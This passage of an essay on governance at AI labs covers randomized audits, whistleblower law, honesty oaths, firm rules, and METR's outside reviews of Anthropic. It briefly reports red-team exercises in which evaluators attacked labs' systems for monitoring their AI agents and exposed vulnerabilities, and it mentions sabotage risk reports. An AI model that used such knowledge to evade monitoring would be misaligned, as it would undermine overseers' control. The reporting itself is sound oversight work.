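1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the full cost of the work.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
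4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That average is small by the usual standard, but the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

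Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The state could therefore get more truthful reports without finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI safety, where there are few qualified evaluators and many of them have friends at the labs.

Random rechecks make repeated lying risky even when each lie will probably go unnoticed. If every reading has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies *n* readings has at least one of them rechecked with probability

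1 − 0.8ⁿ.

A random fifth of the readings has a 49% chance of including at least one false reading if there are three, and an 89% chance if there are ten. A second evaluator could likewise rerun a random fifth of a lab's safety tests, without telling the lab in advance which ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Their auditors also had the support of a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. And pollution is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI labs is "putting the cart before the horse", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can still check whether a lab ran the tests it promised, for as long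 as it promised, and reported all the results. Those checks would catch most of the misconduct discussed here, even if nobody could certify that a model was safe.

### Why more complaints can be good news

Employees may see problems that auditors miss, because auditors often see only what a company shows them. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports that employees of American listed companies had made through internal hotlines and similar channels. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

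This seems backward only if we read the number of reports as a measure of misconduct. The number depends on two things:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that someone reports.

Suppose one company has 100 incidents of misconduct and its employees report 10% of them, while another has 40 incidents and its employees report half. The first company has more misconduct but receives only 10 reports, while the second receives 20. The first company's managers also have less chance of stopping a problem before it reaches a court.

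The finding is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply have both trusting employees and fewer lawsuits. It's also easy to abuse. Carrie Tolstedt gave bank examiners much the same explanation for Wells Fargo's 700 complaints, but it was wrong because the bank kept the quotas that caused them. A lab's directors should ask how many reports proved correct, what changed as a result, and whether the people who made them still work there. They should also worry if a large safety team working to constant launch deadlines never reports anything.

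### Who exposes fraud and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 13% for the media, 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. No single group exposed most of the frauds, so a company that relies on one kind of watchdog will probably miss a lot.

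In 82% of the cases where the employee who spoke up was named, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Some employers may have had other reasons, but colleagues who saw what happened would have concluded that speaking up was risky.

Rewards for exposing fraud seem to help. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money it recovers, usually between 15% and 30%. These rewards are more often available in health care, because the government buys so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

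Making retaliation less costly to employees could also help, because people are more willing to risk their jobs when they can afford to lose them. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to the government when unemployment benefits became more generous.

AI researchers are paid far more than most workers, but they can also lose far more by speaking up. OpenAI's old exit agreements put equity that people had already earned at risk. The largest fine under California's AI safety law is $1 million, so even a 30% whistleblower reward would be only $300,000. Someone with $5 million in shares would care much more about a firm guarantee that they could not lose those shares for speaking up.

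### Boards, ethics programs and pay recovery

The evidence for independent boards is weaker. *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud* (Beasley, 1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 similar companies that had not. Outsiders held about half the board seats at the companies that committed fraud and about 65% at the others. Having an audit committee made no significant difference. Honest executives may be more willing to invite outsiders onto their boards, which would produce the same pattern. Enron committed fraud even though outsiders made up most of its board and a former dean of Stanford's business school chaired its audit committee.

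How well an ethics program works depends heavily on what employees think it is for. Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999) surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six companies for *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance*. Employees reported less unethical conduct where they thought the program was about shared values, and more where they thought it existed to protect top management from blame. But they may have inferred the program's purpose from how their managers already behaved. At an AI lab, a values program could even do harm if it mainly teaches employees that the lab must win.

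A clawback lets a company take back bonuses that executives earned on the basis of false results. It counters goal pressure because an executive who reaches a target dishonestly may lose the reward. Chan and colleagues (2012) found that American companies corrected their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawbacks. That could mean the accounts had become more accurate, or that executives had become less willing to admit mistakes. Chan and colleagues (2015) found that some companies switched to other ways of reaching their targets, such as cutting useful spending.

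Since 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to recover executives' bonuses if they correct their accounts, whether or not anyone was at fault. Anthropic came under this rule when it listed its shares, but the rule doesn't cover misleading safety reports. A lab could adopt the same policy for those reports. An outside evaluator's finding should then trigger the recovery, because executives who lose money by admitting a mistake will be slow to admit one.

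### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives AI lab employees the most specific protections in the United States. Developers of frontier models may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and inform directors and officers of the reports every quarter.

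SB 53 has two important gaps. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who comes across a concealed test result may have to rely on more general laws. It also protects reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to act on them, not to outside evaluators or journalists. If one of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had told METR about a danger, the law would not have protected that conversation.

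SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. That makes written promises enforceable but gives companies a reason to promise less. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Mowshowitz recounts that Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Both may be right, since a court-enforceable promise calls for more caution, but readers need to know which of a lab's two documents the law applies to.

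Federal law mainly protects people who report that someone has broken a law. Anthropic's employees gained some protection when it went public, because federal law bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud. A misleading statement about AI risk could count as fraud if it deceived investors. A danger that breaks no law is harder to report safely. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover serious dangers to public safety and stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. Meanwhile, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

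The European Union's whistleblower rules protect a wider group of people, including contractors and former employees as well as current staff. Since August 2026 they have covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. In some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, they also protect people who go to the press. But an employee in San Francisco may find it hard to use them against an American employer.

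### What the labs have built

After the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 that gives employees an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the responsible scaling officer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, now holds that job. He knows the policy well, but few people have more to lose financially from a serious breach. A trustee or director who owns no shares would be a better person to receive such reports.

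Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to meeting that standard. Its trustees have no financial stake, and Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that it could eventually elect a majority of the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. But the design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. That protects investors from reckless trustees but weakens the Trust when it is most likely to disagree with investors. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough if most of the staff threaten to leave.

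The Trust's newer power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers may matter more in practice. Trustees would probably remove an executive only in an extreme emergency, but they could request a review several times a year. Regular reviews would also seem less like accusations.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in 2024. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its powers part of their terms for the company's 2025 restructuring. On safety and security matters, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit corporation must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. At the time of the restructuring, however, most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board. Deciding whether to delay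 a release is also much harder for a committee if staff have already planned the launch than if the committee approved the tests and their passing scores months earlier.

Anthropic has also tried using its own AI model for internal review. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, then asked whether a draft risk report misrepresented or left out information, or redacted too much, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure that a Claude model was judging Anthropic's work. An AI system can read far more internal messages than any outside team, so this could be a way to find omissions with little effort. But Anthropic built the reviewer, wrote its instructions and chose what it could see, so this can't replace outside review.

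### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot that produced its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. These reviews have found problems. In its May 2026 review, for example, METR objected that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's models provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

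METR's *Updates* also lists two exercises in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking a lab's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The first was at Anthropic, and the second, with a colleague from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI. Both exposed new vulnerabilities. These exercises resemble Gujarat's rechecks more than a review of a report does, because the outsiders tested the system themselves. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

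METR's work in the fall of 2026 was a harder test of outside review. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. The team wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speedup was due to AI.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

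The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public sentence was defensible if taken literally, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would not have guessed how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic itself thought it might be over. Misleading the public this way could count as misconduct if someone chose the wording for that purpose. Nobody has shown that, and a company set on concealment would hardly have given METR the private version that exposed the gap. Motivated reasoning is a more likely explanation, since people just short of an unwelcome threshold will naturally describe their position as "not yet".

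METR's own estimate was also uncertain. By October it thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny sets out the benchmark evidence behind this:

| Method | Estimated speedup |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
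| Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

With a range that wide, outsiders need to see the rest of the evidence. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to say so, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a silent redaction, though readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

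McCandlish accepted that outsiders can't easily check METR's work with so much redacted, but said the missing details had commercial value and could help rival labs speed up. That is a serious reason, especially for anyone worried about a race. It is also very convenient for Anthropic, because a redaction can hide either a trade secret or an embarrassing number, and only people who have seen the passage can tell which. Anthropic could let the Trust appoint someone to read each redacted passage and decide whether it needs to stay secret.

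Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team shows why outsiders would want that figure. Without it, they can't tell whether Anthropic's use of computing power matches its stated priorities.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

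The review corrected the public record, but it came late. METR published it in November, and the August report it reviewed covered models from mid-July. A lab that expects to be corrected may write its next report more carefully, and the new audits seem to have affected Gujarat's plants in the same way. But the plants knew that a regulator would act on a bad reading, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

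### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, which should shorten such delays. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement and urged other labs to do the same, citing the supervisors some governments place inside banks. Anthropic says it also signed an accord with the White House in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

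*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment at Anthropic in October. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

Accenture, Anthropic's other main embedded evaluator, has closer business ties to the company. Stanciuc reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the arrangement over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. The table compares both arrangements with Gujarat's.

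| Evaluator | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random assignment | A central fund | Not the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic or METR |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, by ending the contract |

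Both of Anthropic's arrangements look more like Gujarat's old system in who appoints and dismisses the evaluator. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, so METR can't check the company as a regulator checks a bank. That is correct, but Anthropic has praised METR in public, so dismissing it after a critical report would be embarrassing. That risk constrains Anthropic somewhat, though less than a law would.

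The comparison with banks is less favorable than Amodei may have intended. Wells Fargo's federal regulator had examiners working inside the bank for years, with legal powers that METR lacks, and it still failed to follow up the complaints properly. Examiners who work alongside a company's staff can also come to see its problems as the staff do. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, alleged that the Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But in 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on recordings she had made, which renewed concern that examiners were too deferential to the banks they worked in.

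Labs could address this by rotating embedded evaluators every year or two and having someone who doesn't work on site review their findings. They could also pay into a common fund run by an independent body that appoints evaluators for fixed terms and has sole power to dismiss them. Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because no pooled or government funding exists yet, but it and the other labs that signed the White House accord could start a pool. Choosing evaluators at random would have to wait until more organizations can do the work, since a random draw from three or four candidates would change little.

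### The structures compared

The table runs roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Structure | What it counters | Best evidence | Does any lab have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom a third party assigns and pays, with random rechecks | Dependence on the client | Duflo and colleagues' randomized trial, with 80% fewer false reports | No |
| Protection from retaliation | Fear of losing income | More safety complaints when unemployment benefits rose | Partly, through SB 53, EU law and the labs' own policies |
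| Rewards for whistleblowers | Loyalty and the cost of speaking up | Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere | Not for AI dangers as such; the SEC can reward reports of securities violations |
| Internal reporting channels | Silence, and managers who lose sight of a problem | Fewer later lawsuits at companies with more reports | Yes, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Pay recovery | Goal pressure | Fewer corrected accounts, which could have two explanations | Anthropic, for misstated accounts only |
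| Independent directors or trustees | Leaders' motivated reasoning | More outsiders on the boards of companies without fraud | Partly, through Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's safety committee |
| Ethics programs based on values | Ethical fading | A survey of employees at six companies | Unclear from public documents |
| Embedded evaluators | Selective disclosure | METR's reviews of Anthropic, with no comparison group | Anthropic; OpenAI has promised similar access |

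## Which personal rules and group heuristics work?

One employee or team can adopt a rule in an afternoon, while independent auditors and new laws take years to arrange. But the two most famous rules from psychology have not held up, though they once seemed to work with almost no effort.

### Two reminders that failed

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. They described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers. Signing first was meant to counter ethical fading by bringing ethics to mind before anyone had a chance to cheat. Governments around the world tried moving the signature to the top.

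*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people. All five of the original authors coauthored it. Signing first made no difference in any of the studies, including a direct repeat of the first experiment with 1,235 participants. The paper also reports that, in the old field data, the customers who would sign at the bottom already had about 15,000 more miles on their odometers than the others before the study began, a gap that random assignment should almost never produce.

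In 2021 the research integrity blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the field data, and the journal retracted the paper. Big Think reports that Ariely created the spreadsheet and was the last to modify it. It also reports that he said the insurance company had carried out the work, and that all five authors denied faking anything. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later presented evidence of tampering in the first laboratory experiment too. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after investigating her work. She denies falsifying data.

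The other famous reminder was the Ten Commandments. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that students who tried to recall the commandments before marking their own puzzles claimed fewer correct answers than students who recalled ten books. Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in many laboratories. In their main analysis of 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 *more* puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

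These failures are part of a wider problem. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analyzed 286 results from 99 articles published before 2019. He estimated that exact replications of the statistically significant results would succeed only 38% of the time. Of the 61 articles that reported several results, 11 had results that looked too good to be true.

### What an honesty oath can do

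Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*. They suggested 98 ideas for oaths, picked the 20 they thought most promising, and added a plain promise to give honest information. They then assigned 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to one of these 21 oaths or to none. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their own income, and paid a 35% "tax" to the Red Cross on the amount they reported. The researchers knew how much each person had actually earned.

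| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who underreported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to be honest about income from this task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, plus "misreporting is forbidden" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, plus "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Plain promise, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

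On average, an oath raised the share of income reported by 3.9 percentage points. Ten of the 21 oaths clearly worked better than no oath, with gains of 4.5 to 8.5 points. The best of many results is usually partly due to luck, so the researchers adjusted the top gain to 7.4 points.

The most effective oaths named the specific behavior or rule, while appeals to character, trust and compassion did little. However, no oath reliably beat the plain promise once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the advantage of specific wording still needs a direct test. Experts could not predict which oaths would work, and the forecasts of the researchers who designed the trial barely correlated with the results.

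Ariely and Mazar are among the trial's many authors, which will worry some readers. Ariely has since had a second paper retracted, on procrastination, after outsiders found signs of data tampering (Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*), though that doesn't establish who tampered with the data. Janis Zickfeld managed and analyzed the oath trial's data. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven preregistered studies, also found a small benefit. It found no credible evidence that feeling committed to a partner makes people less honest, which counts against the more alarming interpretations of the dice games.

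A smaller experiment, *Collective Honesty?*, found that 2 of 20 people exaggerated their scores after signing at the top of a form, compared with 9 of 23 who signed nothing. This suggests that promising may matter even if the position of the signature doesn't. The result doesn't support the 2012 claim, because nobody in the comparison signed at the bottom.

IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) reports that Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the trial's authors, recommends oaths for workplaces where staff report things that are hard to verify. Safety testing is a good example. A statement such as "I share our commitment to safety" resembles the weak oaths, while "I ran every test our policy lists for this model, and this report includes all the results" is closer to the strong ones. Retyping the best oath raised compliance by 12.6 points, compared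 with 5.0 for ticking a box, so a lab might ask the head of testing to write out the second statement.

The gain might not last, since participants made only one promise, to strangers, minutes before a single chance to cheat for a small reward. Signing too often can also weaken a promise, as it did in the Army. A lab should probably require attestations only for a few important reports and check some of those reports, since nearly a fifth of people cheated even under the most effective oath.

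### Does ethics training help?

Waples and colleagues (2009) combined evaluations of 25 business ethics courses and found only a minimal effect overall. Such evaluations often measure how students reason about a written case, which may have little to do with how they act at work.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied real misconduct in *Can ethics be taught?* and found a more encouraging result. In 2010 the American qualifying exam for investment advisers cut its coverage of rules and ethics in favor of technical material. Advisers who had passed the older version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than colleagues at the same employer, in the same place and year, who had passed the newer one. Advisers weren't assigned to exams at random, but comparing colleagues rules out many other explanations. Advisers had to pass the exam to do the job. A lab could similarly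 require staff to pass a test on its safety commitments before they can approve a release.

### The argument for firm rules

Oaths and training help people who would otherwise forget or bend a rule, but they do less for someone who knows the rule and sincerely believes that breaking it will save lives. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that such a person should keep the rule anyway.

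He argues from evolution that our ancestors could gain from seizing power while honestly believing they were doing it for the tribe, so we may have inherited a tendency to see our own power grabs as good for everyone. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, the feeling that a dishonest act would help humanity is weak evidence that it would, because people would often have that feeling even if the act wouldn't help.

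Yudkowsky's remedy is to forbid cheating for power even when it *would* benefit the tribe. He prefers that wording because people told to distrust apparent benefits will answer that in their case the benefit is real. He still judges rules by their consequences. He thinks humans get better results by refusing to calculate in certain cases, though he wouldn't apply the same restriction to an AI that made well-calibrated estimates. This is a direct answer to Sam Bankman-Fried, who told Caroline Ellison that utilitarian defenses of "don't lie" didn't work.

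The evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the argument depends only on the weaker premise that people err in their own favor. The experiment in which mock plaintiffs and defendants read the same accident file is good evidence for that premise.

Two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky (2022) raised a similar worry for different reasons in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He points out that maximizing one thing means sacrificing everything else for it, which is a terrible idea unless you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize "good", which they can't measure and disagree about. He expected that if 80% of the movement's utilitarians thought their theory required honesty and 20% thought it didn't, the community would be unusually dishonest, partly because honesty works better where it is common.

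At the time, he thought effective altruists mostly avoided this because they were moderate people with mixed values. After FTX, he said he would write that part less reassuringly. One commenter had replied to the original essay that the stronger pressures on the movement already favored moderation, since people want to be liked and to live ordinary lives. That is probably true of most members, but less so of a rich founder surrounded by employees who share the cause, and one such person can do most of the damage.

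Moderation is also hard to check. Colleagues may disagree about whether someone has become too single-minded, but they can usually find out whether a report describes a test that nobody ran.

### How often is a feeling of justification right?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a sincere person might distrust their own judgment. Suppose that breaking a certain rule is truly justified in 1% of the cases where someone considers it. People feel justified in 90% of those cases, and also in 5% of the cases where they aren't. Among 10,000 cases, 100 are truly justified, and people recognize 90 of them. In the other 9,900, they wrongly feel justified 495 times. The chance that the feeling is right is therefore

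90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

These people are quite good judges, wrongly feeling justified in only 5% of unjustified cases. But real exceptions are so rare that when they do feel justified, they are still wrong most of the time. This result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Cases where breaking the rule is truly justified | How often people feel justified when they are | How often they feel justified when they aren't | Chance that the feeling is right |
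|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 4% |

Nobody has measured these rates for AI labs. The third row shows that a firm rule makes less sense where good reasons to break it come up often, so a few narrow rules are better than many broad ones.

### What about a real emergency?

Critics of firm rules object that a 15% chance can be worth taking. If a justified breach does *B* units of good and an unjustified one does *H* units of harm, breaking the rule has a positive expected value when

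0.15*B* > 0.85*H*,

or when *B* is more than about five and a half times *H*. Someone who thinks that a lie might prevent human extinction will say that *B* is vastly larger than that.

But high stakes also make it easier to feel justified. If the belief that humanity is in danger raises the error rate from 5% to 20%, as in the last row, *B* has to be 22 times *H*. The harm also grows, because a false statement about a dangerous AI system could help cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Counting the stakes on only one side is the same mistake as betting customers' deposits without counting the customers' losses.

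This reply doesn't cover every emergency. The Army captain who falsified a report to keep a lieutenant with the unit may have saved soldiers' lives, and a rule with no exceptions would have forbidden the false report. One solution is to write a narrow exception in advance and let someone else decide when it applies. But the exception can grow, as Anthropic's exception to its pause did in 2024.

Emergencies also rarely require deception. A lab that has to release a model before finishing its tests can say so, and outsiders can then object or prepare. It may need to keep a security flaw secret for a time, but it can do that without denying that the flaw exists.

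Firm rules can still fail, because people who have to keep a rule will argue about whether it applies, as Anthropic found with its pledge to pause. The best rules therefore leave little doubt about when they apply.

### Five heuristics people use

People who work in AI safety recommend several habits for catching their own rationalizations. No one appears to have tested whether any of these habits reduces misconduct at an AI lab or a similar organization, but psychologists and economists have studied habits very similar to most of them.

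A **written red line** states what would make someone object or resign, and the date on which they will check. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of plans in the form "if X happens, I will do Y" and found that they helped people reach their goals (d = 0.65). Most of the plans concerned things like health and study, which are easier to act on than a plan to resign. The date matters because people compare each change with the last one and can miss how much has changed overall. A specific condition, such as "the company hasn't published the test results it promised by June 1", is also easier to check than "the company has stopped caring about safety", which never clearly comes true.

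In the **publication test**, people ask themselves whether they would be willing to publish their real reasons. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that people think more self-critically if they learn, before deciding, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it, and if they have already decided, they defend the decision. A lab employee would therefore do better to imagine a skeptical stranger before deciding. The test also depends on people acting on the answer. Greg Brockman imagined an unfriendly account of OpenAI's conduct when he wrote in his journal about how Elon Musk could describe it.

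**Appointing a dissenter** means asking one member of a team to argue against the plan. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. The group knows that the assigned critic doesn't mean it. A team would do better to find someone who opposes the plan and give them time to write down why. These experiments measured the quality of people's thinking, so an effect on honesty is plausible but not established.

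**Outside advice.** The example with invented numbers shows why this could help. Suppose that a second person has the same error rates but makes their mistakes independently. If both feel that breaking the rule is justified, the chance that they are right rises from 15% to

(0.01 × 0.9²) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.05²) ≈ 77%.

If the second person shares all of the first one's blind spots, it stays at 15%. A colleague at the next desk who owns the same shares and fears the same rival is much closer to this case. Choosing the adviser before knowing what the answer will be, and asking only once, also matters. The Hewlett-Packard officials instead kept going back to the legal department. Confidentiality can make outside advice hard to get, but an employee can usually describe a dilemma to a lawyer without breaching it.

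Evidence from company executives is mixed on whether **a smaller financial stake** reduces misconduct. Burns and Kedia (2006) found more misreporting at companies whose chief executives held stock options that were more sensitive to the share price, but Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006) found no consistent link between executives' equity and accounting fraud. Neither study shows what would happen if a safety researcher turned down shares. Turning them down would at least remove one reason to hope that a model passes its tests, and the researcher would lose less money by resigning.

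### Joining a lab with your eyes open

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used several of these habits when he moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) explains the decision and sets out the case against it at length.

Carlsmith put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. But he judged that the world was better with Anthropic than without it. He also thought his own job could do good even if he was wrong about the company, because somebody has to use the time gained by slowing AI development to learn how to make AI safe.

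He took several precautions. He would need Anthropic's approval only for what he wrote about his work there, and could write freely about anything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself. If he ended up writing less than he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He would keep in touch with people who saw AI differently, and arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or see his shares lose value.

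These precautions are better than those most people take, but some are hard to check. He set no date for reviewing how much he had written, and a person who is slowly becoming more cautious may just think he has less to say. Declining equity would have been stricter than planning to be comfortable with losing it, particularly for someone whose work includes judging how an AI should behave. He conceded that he was adding to the concentration of safety researchers at one company, and that some risk of distorted judgment remained.

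### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, instead asked safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. He published his appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), on October 8 as a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He had fallen into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe", until ChatGPT made that impossible.

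Bengio accepts that people have real reasons to stay at the companies, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claims that America must win the race and that one company can be trusted to win it.

He has an interest in the outcome. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. The letter says that LawZero and groups like it need "people like you". His confession makes him sympathetic when he writes about motivated reasoning, but it can't show that any particular employee is making the mistake he made. Carlsmith's conclusion was convenient too, because it let him take a job he wanted.

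The two men agree about the danger and the need to slow down, but they disagree about what a careful person changes by working inside an AI company. An employee has a good answer to Bengio if their tests can delay a model or change what the company is willing to release, but not if they mostly clear away the last objections before each launch. Both kinds of job can exist on the same team. An employee could find out which one they have by listing the decisions that went differently last year because of their work.

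Carlsmith also wrote before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and before the incidents with AI agents in 2026. He wished then that he were more confident Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. People who accepted his argument in 2025 have reason to reconsider whether they still find it persuasive.

People who leave a lab have options besides joining a rival or starting a nonprofit. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explained that he was moving to METR, where he could use what he knew about the labs to evaluate them.

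### What departures do to the people who remain

A resignation can encourage others to speak. Benton had planned to explain his move at some point, but wrote sooner because Jacob Coxon resigned that week. Nolan notes that, unlike earlier resignations, Coxon's drew public support from important staff who stayed.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram found a strong version of this effect in his obedience experiments. In a standard setup, 65% of participants gave what they thought were electric shocks up to the maximum level. When two other people, secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue, only 10% of participants went to the maximum. The two refusers stayed in the room, however, whereas an employee who resigns usually can't take part in the next decision.

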